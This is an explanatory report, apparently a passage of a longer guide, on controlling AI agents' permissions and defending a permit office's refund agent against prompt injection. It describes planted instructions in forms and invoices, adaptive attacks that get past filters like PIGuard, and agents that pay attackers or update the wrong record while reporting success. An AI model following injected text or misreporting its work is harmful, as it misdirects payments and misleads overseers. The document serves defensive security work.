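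An office must also decide how often to check an agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions and can use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents. The Directorate recommends checking every request afresh through a central service that applies the current policy.

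Short-lived tokens only partly replace checks against the current policy. If the permit office withdraws the agent's right to pay at 9:20, a token issued at 9:19 may still be valid until 9:29. A payment system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it, but one that also checks the current policy will refuse it. An agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker told Help Net Security that such a token is "a long-lived secret by another name".

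### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When an agent gives part of its task to a sub-agent, it should pass on no more authority than it has, and usually much less. If the permit agent asks a sub-agent to find the payer's bank account, the sub-agent needs to read one entry in the payee register, but not to change it or make a payment. The identity service can issue the sub-agent a new token with only that read permission and an earlier expiry time. The same rule applies if the sub-agent creates another sub-agent, so no agent in the chain has more authority than the one that created it.

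Forwarding the first token would be easier, but it would let every program along the way make payments. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry the limits along a chain of people and agents. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and that an unapproved delegation should at least have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

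Even a read-only sub-agent may return the wrong account number, by mistake or because an attacker controls it. The payment system should therefore get the payee's account number from the register rather than from a model.

### Registering a payee and paying it

If the payment system pays only registered payees, the register becomes the obvious target. Anyone who can add an account and then order a payment can send money to themselves. Offices have long prevented this through separation of duties, which bars the identity that registers a payee from also paying it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a thief has to steal two credentials instead of one.

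An agent can get around this rule without breaking any of its individual permissions. Suppose one clerk may register payees, another may pay them, and the permit agent may do either when a clerk asks. The agent registers a payee at the first clerk's request and later pays that payee at the second's. Both requests pass the intersection rule, but one agent has done both jobs. The office can prevent this by giving the agent only one of the two permissions. If the agent needs both, the payment system must check who registered the payee and refuse the payment if the same agent or clerk orders it.

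Someone also has to find such combinations across different systems. According to MeriTalk, DISA's current process for setting up accounts does not automatically check for conflicting privileges across applications, and the agency links this gap to weaknesses in its financial audits.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing agents into separate roles, such as a reader that gathers information and an actuator that makes changes. This protects well against stolen credentials, but less well against mistakes if both agents run on the same model, since both may accept the same forged invoice.

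### Permissions that grow

Even a well-designed set of permissions tends to widen. For example, a case fails because the agent can't read a file, so someone grants it access to the whole folder. The extra access doesn't disrupt the agent's work, so nobody notices it or has a reason to remove it.

An agent can also become more dangerous while its permissions stay the same. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists "identity drift" among the risks. This happens when an agent's capabilities grow, for instance because the office switches to a stronger model, but nobody reconsiders its level of authorisation. Kantara also warns of orphaned identities, which remain after an office retires the agent, and of dormant credentials that still work.

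Agents may find leftover credentials themselves. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials during a cybersecurity evaluation and shared access information with one another. An agent's access therefore depends on the passwords it can find as well as the permissions on its own token.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat assistant owned by Salesloft, to enter the Salesforce databases of companies that had connected the two products. Google's threat intelligence group reported that the attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. A chat assistant needs to look up contacts and save conversations, but it rarely needs to export thousands of support cases. The extra access did no visible harm until the tokens were stolen, when all of it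 became available to the attackers.

The remedies are mostly routine administration. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The permit office could also list the permissions its agent hasn't used in three months and remove them unless someone can explain why the agent needs them. The explanation matters because a permission needed only for the annual accounts would go unused for most of the year.

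### The Five Eyes guidance

The five countries whose agencies wrote the May 2026 guidance form an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes. The guidance sorts the security risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** an organisation connects components without checking their permissions or fails to separate agents from one another.
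- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** staff can't work out which agent or design choice caused an outcome.

These categories overlap. In the guidance's procurement scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

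An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully written requests. These get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The agent is a confused deputy, and the audit logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity.

Three controls could have limited the damage. If the tool had had its own identity, with authority only for its small job, a request to change a contract would have stood out. Separation of duties would have required one identity to change a contract and another to approve payments under it. Checking every call against the current task could have blocked payments that matched no open purchase. None of these controls would have kept the attacker out of the tool, and the attacker might still have approved a false invoice that looked like the day's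 ordinary work.

The guidance's general advice is more restrictive than its list of controls. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests they consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. The permit office, for example, could stop charging fees it often has to refund.

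It is unclear whether the permit agent's work would count as low-risk. The mean refund is only €80, but applications contain names, addresses and bank details, which many offices would treat as sensitive. Under the guidance, organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it sets no threshold for low risk. It also recommends safeguards for high-stakes actions, including human approval, which organisations would hardly need if they limited agents to low-risk tasks. The advice is easier to apply to individual actions than to whole jobs. On that reading, the office could let the agent sort applications by permit type long before letting it pay refunds. This fits the guidance's recommendation of phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing over time.

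The agencies use hypothetical scenarios and don't report how often such attacks happen or how much each control reduces them. Their recommendations rest largely on experience with older kinds of software, which is relevant because agents use the same tokens, accounts and databases.

### NIST's work since February 2026

NIST has taken up the more practical question of how to build these controls from existing standards. In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate this with commercial products. The project would initially cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave unknown agents from outside, such as one that a permit applicant sends to file a claim, for later.

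The standards under consideration include OAuth, for tokens; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts and could help with orphaned agents. Booth and colleagues also asked how an organisation can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

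In September, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency finalised their guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover token lifetimes, verification and revocation. On 27 October, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system that authorises an agent's actions should be separate from the model that selects which actions to attempt.

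To stop a confused deputy, NIST calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. In the permit office, delegation alone wouldn't be enough. Delegation identifies the request as coming from a trainee, but this achieves nothing if the payment system then checks only the agent's permissions. And if a model made the access decision, it might respond differently to a persuasive request than to a plain one.

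NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems, so offices don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy. In November, it published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants wanted stronger governance of agents' accounts, credentials and permissions, and warned that isolating one computer may not contain a compromised agent with access to many connected services.

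### What tight permissions cost

People use agents partly because they can't list every step in advance, so an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes be unable to open a file it needs to settle a case. It may then stop, or look for a way around the restriction. Each refusal also creates work for staff, who have to decide whether it was correct.

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, argues that writing an access policy is easier than operating it. Every request needs a quick answer based on current information. If the service that checks requests against the policy fails, the office must either stop work or let requests through unchecked.

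Narrow permissions can cost more than they save by preventing ordinary errors. Suppose they wrongly block 2% of the permit office's 10,000 annual cases, and a clerk spends 15 minutes on each blocked case. That takes 50 hours a year. If maintaining the rules takes another 100 hours and staff time costs €40 an hour, the office spends €6,000 a year, as much as its entire expected loss from errors. Halving that loss would save only €3,000.

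The stronger financial argument for narrow permissions is that they can prevent rare, large losses. If a thief used the broad credential to take €30,000 an hour for ten hours, the office would lose €300,000. Narrow permissions that prevented such a theft would cover the €3,000 shortfall if the theft otherwise had at least a 1% chance of happening each year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for a permit office. The calculation also leaves out the disclosure of applicants' data, which may matter more than the money.

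Good design can reduce the drawbacks. The permit office handles thousands of similar claims, so it can write one template and have its program fill in the claim, payee and amount. It can also separate proposing an action from carrying it out, as Thakker suggests for infrastructure changes, so that an agent without permission to pay can still prepare the refund for a clerk. If the policy service fails, the office could let the agent keep reading the claims it already has open but stop all payments, because a delayed refund is usually easier to correct than a wrong one.

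Tight permissions can also reduce the time staff spend reviewing an agent's actions. At the October event that MeriTalk covered, Rojas doubted that agencies with staff cuts and limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step. He wanted them to rely more on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. Their disagreement matters less for actions the agent has no permission to take, since nobody has to review those.

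These replies work best for routine cases. If the office asks an agent to find out why refunds rose last year, nobody can say beforehand which records it will need. The office could let it read a wide range of files, after staff remove names and bank details, but not let it change or send anything or make payments. The agent might still miss the explanation if it depended on the removed details.

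## When an incoming document carries instructions

Narrow permissions limit what the permit office's agent can do, but outsiders still influence what it does within those limits. The agent has to read what applicants send, and an applicant can write anything on a form.

Suppose an architect files a refund claim for a fee that her client paid. In the remarks box, she adds a note asking the office's AI agent to replace the client's bank account number with hers. A clerk would probably find this suspicious, but the agent may make the change. This is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction to follow. An honest applicant could also submit such a note unknowingly, in an attached contractor's invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page.

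### Permitted to do what the note asks

With the permissions described for claim 4,117, the architect's note would fail because the agent can't open the payee register. But people change banks, and an office with many returned refunds might let its agent update payees' account numbers. The agent would then have permission to follow the note. It changes the account, a clerk orders the payment, as separation of duties requires, and the payment system sends €80 to a registered payee. Every permission check has worked correctly, but the agent is a confused deputy because it has made a change that the architect could not have made herself.

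The office could withdraw this permission, but others are too useful to remove. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The permit agent has to write to applicants, so it will always have some way to send information out.

### Why the model may follow the note

A program can send a database its command and its data separately, so the database doesn't run a surname that looks like a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. The office's program joins the standing instructions, the clerk's request and the form into one text, and the model uses all of it to produce its output. The program can mark where the form begins and ends, and developers train models to give the office's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that some wordings overcome.

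Developers also can't train the model to ignore every request in a form, because a refund application is itself a request. The agent has to act on the claim, and sometimes on a genuine change of account. A change of account is genuine only if the writer has the authority to ask for it, and the agent can't tell that from the text alone.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends filters that remove suspicious text before the model reads it, but describes controls on input as a partial remedy. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a filter can fail. A user asks a banking agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has planted text. When the text openly tells the agent to send money elsewhere, a filter called PIGuard removes most of it and the attack fails. A second version looks like an ordinary part of the bill, with an amount due and a notice that the payee's account has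 changed. PIGuard leaves this version in, and the agent pays the attacker and reports that it has settled the bill.

A clerk might have paid that bill too. Fraudsters sent false notices of changed bank details long before language models existed, and careful accounts departments check such notices by calling the supplier on a number they already have. The office can use the same check on its agent's work.

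### Reading without tools

An office can also separate the component that reads untrusted text from the agent that acts, giving tools only to the acting agent and never passing it the text. In the permit office, the reading component would return only a claim number, a withdrawal date and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code would check the format of each field before passing it on. The architect's note might cause the reading component to return the wrong date, but a date field can't carry an instruction to change a bank account.

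The protection depends on keeping the fields narrow. If the reader also returns a summary of the remarks, the summary may include the architect's request. The office could send a clerk the claims that depend on the remarks, but this is practical only if there are few such claims.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines this separation with a plan that one model writes before either model reads any untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. It could handle a refund as follows:

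1. A "privileged" model sees the clerk's request but not the form. It writes a short program that reads the form, looks up the payer, works out the refund and pays it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the form, it asks a "quarantined" model without tools to extract the details.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
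4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the office's policies and allows or refuses the call.

The privileged model never reads the architect's note, so the note can't add a step to this plan, but it can still corrupt a value. If the plan takes the account number from the form, the quarantined model might return the architect's number. CaMeL therefore also tracks where data came from. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the payee register would stop the payment. The tags on who may read a value could stop the agent from putting the client's address in a letter to the architect.

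Tracking gets harder when the agent combines values. In the design that Nikolaou and colleagues add to CaMeL, a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. If the refund depends on the fee, which comes from the office's ledger, and the withdrawal date, which comes from the form, the refund amount counts as untrusted. A policy that bars untrusted amounts would then block an honest claim. The office could take the date from its own records, have a clerk confirm it, or relax the policy. The design also checks the whole plan against such policies before the plan runs, so the office can find some of these conflicts before the agent changes anything.

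The permit office may not need a model to write the plan, since a programmer could hard-code its six steps. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues listed tracking the origin of prompts and data as an area of interest, and asked what could limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It lists three properties, of which an agent should have no more than two within a session:

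- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

The permit agent has all three properties, since it reads applicants' forms, sees bank details and writes to applicants. A clerk who spent three minutes approving each of its 10,000 cases a year would need 500 hours. At €40 an hour, that would cost €20,000, more than three times the office's expected loss from errors. The alternative is to split the work, so that one session only reads the forms (property A) and another sees bank details and writes to applicants (properties B and C). But if the first session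 passes free text to the second, the second has property A as well.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not deal with an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. Combining A and C also needs care, because an injection could make an agent that reads claims and sends official letters wrongly refuse someone's claim, even if the agent had no access to private records. Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful impact on an agent without sensitive access, but its example is a test environment.

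### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, became a popular way to test such defences. An agent works on a task such as paying a bill, and one of its tools returns text with a planted instruction. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) explains that testers measure how many user tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker's instruction succeeds. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program checks what has changed in the test environment, so a payment that the agent only claims to have made doesn't count.

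AgentDojo's original scores are now mostly of historical interest because they describe older models facing fixed, hand-written attacks. A defence can score well by recognising the wording of those attacks, which a real attacker can change.

Ma and colleagues therefore built attacks that adapt to the defence. A separate model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. They tested ten defences and five models on 389 combinations of user task and attack, covering banking, workplace chat and travel. The table shows two OpenAI models and six of the defences. PIGuard and DataFilter remove suspicious text. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to actions that fit the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where values came from.

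| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed without attack | GPT-5.4-mini: fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 71.9% |
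| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 66.7% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones got past it when it protected GPT-4o-mini. (The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.)

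CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 15 of the 57 user tasks with it, compared with 38 without a defence. Some of this drop probably comes from tasks that require the agent to use a value from an outside document, such as paying a bill that names its own payee. A permit office that keeps its payees in a register might see a smaller drop, but it would have to test this on its own claims because results vary a lot with the tasks. On AgentDyn, a second, more open-ended set of tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. Four of ROPE's five authors also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

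The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the document. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, 31% when the agent had to find details in a document, and 54% when the document determined the action itself, although the last figure comes from only 24 cases. A clerk who asks the agent to settle claim 4,117 therefore takes less risk than one who tells it to carry out whatever requests it finds in the inbox.

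Tests of web-browsing agents are less advanced. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that earlier adaptive tests of these agents' defences were limited in scope.

### Better models or outside limits

Better training clearly helps. With no defence, GPT-5.4-mini resisted adaptive attacks better than GPT-4o-mini did with either filter. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also undefended, carried out the attacker's instruction in only 7 of the 389 cases. Adding CaMeL reduced this to 2, but the number of user tasks completed fell from 40 to 23. An office could reasonably decide that CaMeL isn't worth using, especially since a difference of five cases may be chance.

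Human attackers found similar differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and could revise their attacks as they went. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. One could argue that if this trend continues, institutions will soon be able to rely on the model and avoid the burden of outside limits.

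The 0.5% rate measures how hard it is to find a working attack, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it. In the reruns, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model succeeded at least half the time on the same model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Ordinary errors at a rate of 0.5% would give the permit office about 50 bad cases a year, but an architect with a working note could put it in every claim she files.

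The competition favoured attackers more than a permit office would. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas an architect would have to guess how the office's agent works, and each failed attempt would leave a suspicious claim on file under her name. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, which is higher than their headline success rates.

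*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier competition, in which a selected set of attacks got most models to break nearly every policy tested within ten tries. Ma and colleagues also cite a study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers with ample resources and full knowledge of the defence defeated most defences based on prompts or filters more than 90% of the time. That study did not test designs that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model.

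Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that training alone isn't enough and call for defences in the system around the model. Their position is the stronger one for payments. If the payment system accepts account numbers only from the register, and the agent can't change the register, no wording on a form can redirect a refund to a new account, whichever model the office uses.

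External limits offer less protection when a decision depends on what the form says. The architect's note might get the agent to accept a false withdrawal date and grant a refund to the registered payee. A better-trained model would make this less likely. The office could check the date against its own withdrawal record, which would also catch applicants who simply lie about it.

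## Checking each proposed action before it runs

After the model chooses an action and before any money moves, ordinary software checks the action against the permit office's own withdrawal record, so the check works no matter what an applicant writes. The office can put every action its agent proposes through a series of such checks.

### The path of one refund

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to settle claim 4,117, and the model requests an €80 refund. The checking program then works through these steps:

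1. It looks up the action in its list of known actions. A request to cancel a permit would stop here, because the list has no such action.
2. It confirms that the request has every required field and that each value has the right form.
3. It confirms that both the clerk and the agent may issue refunds.
4. It confirms that the claim belongs to the clerk's office, is still open, and is the one she asked about.
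5. It applies the business rules. The receipts ledger must show a payment, the withdrawal record must show a date within the refund period, and nobody may have paid this refund already.
6. It compares the amount with the fee paid, the limit per refund and the total for the day.
7. It calls the same refund function that the clerks' own screens use, and the payment system pays.

If a step fails, the program refuses the request and tells the model why. The program checks permission before opening the claim, so that a user without access can't learn from the error message whether the claim exists. The last step keeps in place the safeguards that the payment system already applies to clerks. The agent would bypass them if it wrote directly to the database.

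### A contract for refunds

A typed action contract sets out an action's inputs, the conditions for running it, and the function that carries it out. "Typed" means that each input has a declared kind of value, such as a date or an amount. A contract for refunds might look like this:

```
action       issue_refund
inputs       claim     whole number, set by the office's program
             reason    withdrawn | overpaid | duplicate
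             amount    euros, more than 0
permission   clerk and agent may both issue refunds
scope        claim is open and belongs to the clerk's office
rules        exactly one payer in the ledger matches the claim
             amount equals what the fee rule gives for this reason
             no earlier refund on this claim
limits       €500 per refund
             €5,000 in any 24 hours, all agents together
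confirm      a clerk approves refunds above €200
execute      payment_system.refund(claim, payer, amount)
on refusal   name the failed condition and the fields to correct
```

The model supplies only the reason and the amount. The program could calculate the amount itself, but comparing its figure with the model's can reveal that the model has misread something.

Sohail and Haider use similar contracts in their Bounded Autonomy Layer (BAL), software that sits between a language model and a business application. BAL uses the same definition to generate the input format it shows the model and to check the model's requests, so the format and the check can't differ. It also shows the model only the actions the current user is allowed to take.

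A specific refusal can help the agent finish the task. In one trial, a user asked for a new client record for "Acme" without an email address or phone number. BAL listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. With the checks off, the application returned only a general error, and the model tried guessed values before succeeding on its third attempt. A format check can't stop plausible guesses. In the permit office, an invented withdrawal date would pass step 2 and fail only when the program looked it up at step 5.

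Contracts can also contain mistakes. One of Sohail and Haider's contracts lacked default values for some fields, and BAL rejected five requests in a row before they corrected the contract. The permit office could check for such mistakes by running past refunds through a new contract and examining the ones it would have blocked.

### The wrong John

Sohail and Haider tested BAL on a staging copy of a deployed client-management application, using test data and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model. They ran each of 25 scenarios once with the full system and once with three of BAL's layers off: the filter on visible actions, the checks on inputs, and the request for confirmation. The application's own checks stayed on throughout.

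| Kind of scenario | Completed with the full system | Completed without BAL's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous client names | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Several linked actions | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Routine tasks | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Forbidden actions, missing fields, wrong workspace, unpublished actions | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Total | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

The two changes to the wrong record mentioned earlier both happened without BAL's layers, and the full system made no unsafe change. In one scenario, the user asked the model to update John's phone number in a workspace with three clients called John. The model updated the wrong John and reported success. In the other, it attached a note to the wrong client.

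The application's permission and format checks passed the change because the user could edit all three Johns and the phone number was well formed. Neither check had any information about which John the user meant.

With its layers on, BAL searches for "John", finds three matches, and returns the list for the user to choose from instead of making the change. This is disambiguation, and the permit office's contract does the same by requiring exactly one matching payer. But disambiguation works only if the search finds several records. If the agent has already picked the wrong one of two payers with the same name and supplies that person's record number, the search returns one match and the refund goes ahead. Confirmation can catch this error, because BAL holds the action and shows it to the user first, but the user has to notice the mistake.

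The results favour BAL, but they come from its designers, who tested one application with scenarios they had chosen to provoke the failures BAL is meant to stop. The gap in completed tasks is also statistically uncertain. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the layers made no difference, yields a p-value of about 0.07. That test treats the two sets of trials as independent, but both used the same scenarios. A paired test, which accounts for this, gives about 0.03, because all six scenarios with different results favoured the full system. Neither test corrects for running each scenario only once with a model whose answers vary. For the difference in unsafe changes, two against none, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.49, so the case for disambiguation rests on how those two errors happened rather than on their number.

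Sohail and Haider conclude that safety layers can make an agent more useful. The evidence on missing fields supports them. The evidence on linked actions is harder to interpret, since the system without BAL's layers failed all three linked-action scenarios. Sohail and Haider suggest that the pause for confirmation helps the model work through the steps in order. But sending all the actions at once may have caused the failures, for example if an invoice needed the number of a client record that didn't exist yet. In that case, running the actions one at a time might have helped as much as asking a person.

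### Three other kinds of rule

BAL relies on the application's developers to write a contract for every action, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can write its rules for each task. These rules "allow" or "forbid" calls based on the tool's name and arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a "forbid" rule takes precedence over an "allow" rule.

In Progent, a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. For claim 4,117, it might first allow refunds of up to €500, then lower the limit to €80 once the agent has read the ledger. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, compares the old and new rules. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, Progent adopts them automatically. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes ten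 permissions and adds one. An architect's note might lead the model to propose a rule that lets the agent edit the payee register, but the rule wouldn't take effect without approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though Shi and colleagues had it approve every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Progent was less effective against the adaptive attacks described earlier when it protected the weaker GPT-4o-mini. An office can write the rules by hand instead, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this remains error-prone.

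The Open Agent Passport (OAP), described in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), puts an agent's limits in a signed credential. The agent's software must submit each tool call to a policy engine before running it. The engine verifies the passport's signature, confirms that the passport covers this kind of action, and checks the call against fixed rules. A sample refund policy limits the amount, currency and reason. OAP blocks the call if it can't find a policy or reach the service, and it signs a record of every decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

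OAP identifies the agent, but *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a competing design, points out that OAP doesn't authenticate the person behind each message. The permit office would need another check to stop a trainee from making payments through the agent.

Uchibeke's first test compared a setting where the agent could pay anyone with one where it could pay nobody, so the second was bound to look safe. A later test, in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), is more informative. It took 4,371 messages that people had written to trick a simulated bank's agent in a public contest and replayed them against 14 models. In the three settings where the agent was allowed to pay only listed recipients, the models without the check paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a payment.

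Nearly half of the 140 wrong payments came from one contestant's session. The most productive trick was to forge a tool result in the attacker's message so that the recipient appeared verified. This misled seven models but had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list. Uchibeke founded the company that develops OAP, but he counted executed payments rather than relying on anyone's judgment, and he released the data. Because every message came from an attacker, the test can't show how often the check would block honest payments.

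Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps a history of tool calls and their results. Before each new call, it checks whether adding the call to that history would break a rule. If so, it makes the model generate another call. One rule requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and to open only orders that belong to that customer.

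Agent-C can also check the shop's records. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal anyway. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

Across retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows largely from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a rule. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, which is more informative. Completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

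The permit office could use all four approaches for different rules:

| Approach | A rule it could enforce | A mistake that rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| BAL's action contracts | The ledger must show exactly one matching payer | The ledger itself names the wrong payer |
| Progent | For this task, pay only claim 4,117 and at most €80 | The clerk asked for the wrong claim |
| Open Agent Passport | This agent may never pay more than €500 at once | An €80 refund that should have been €40 |
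| Agent-C | Read the receipt before paying | The agent opens the receipt but misreads it |

A check covers only the calls that pass through it. OAP depends on the agent's software to submit each call, so an attacker who controls that software can skip the check. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but then it misses the agent's built-in tools. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues for running the checker in a separate process that the agent can't alter, and for assuming that the agent may already be compromised. To test this design, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful test cases straight to the checker, which blocked 98.9% of them in its default configuration.

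### A hundred refunds of €500

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. With a cap of €500 per refund, a hundred refunds can still cost the office €50,000, and each one passes the check. Someone who wanted to take €5,000 could split it into ten payments.

The checking program therefore has to keep a running total:

**refunds paid in the last 24 hours + this refund ≤ €5,000**

The permit office settles about 40 claims on a working day. At €80 each, granting them all would total €3,200, so a €5,000 cap leaves some room for busy days. An attacker could make at most ten payments at the €500 per-payment limit in any 24 hours. If the cap applied to calendar days instead, the attacker could take €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after.

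The program must also add up payments across all agents, as the contract above does, because three agents with separate €5,000 caps could lose the office €15,000 a day. Requests that arrive at the same moment can push the total over the cap too. Suppose the office has paid €4,600 and two agents each request €400. If the program checks both requests before recording either, both pass and the total reaches €5,400. The program needs to reserve the first €400 before it checks the second request.

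A patient attacker could stay within the daily cap by taking €1,800 a day on top of the €3,200 in ordinary refunds. A second cap of €80,000 a month would stop this after 16 working days, by which time the attacker would have taken €28,800. A limit per payee could stop it much sooner if all the money went to one person.

Limits on the number of actions are useful even when no money is involved. An agent that misreads a mailing rule could send 500 decisions to the wrong people in a few minutes, and each letter would disclose someone's data. A limit of 60 letters a day would stop most of those letters from going out that day and still leave room for the usual 40. Such limits will sometimes delay legitimate actions, for instance when the city cancels a large event and refunds all the permit fees at once. A clerk could then raise the limit for a day.

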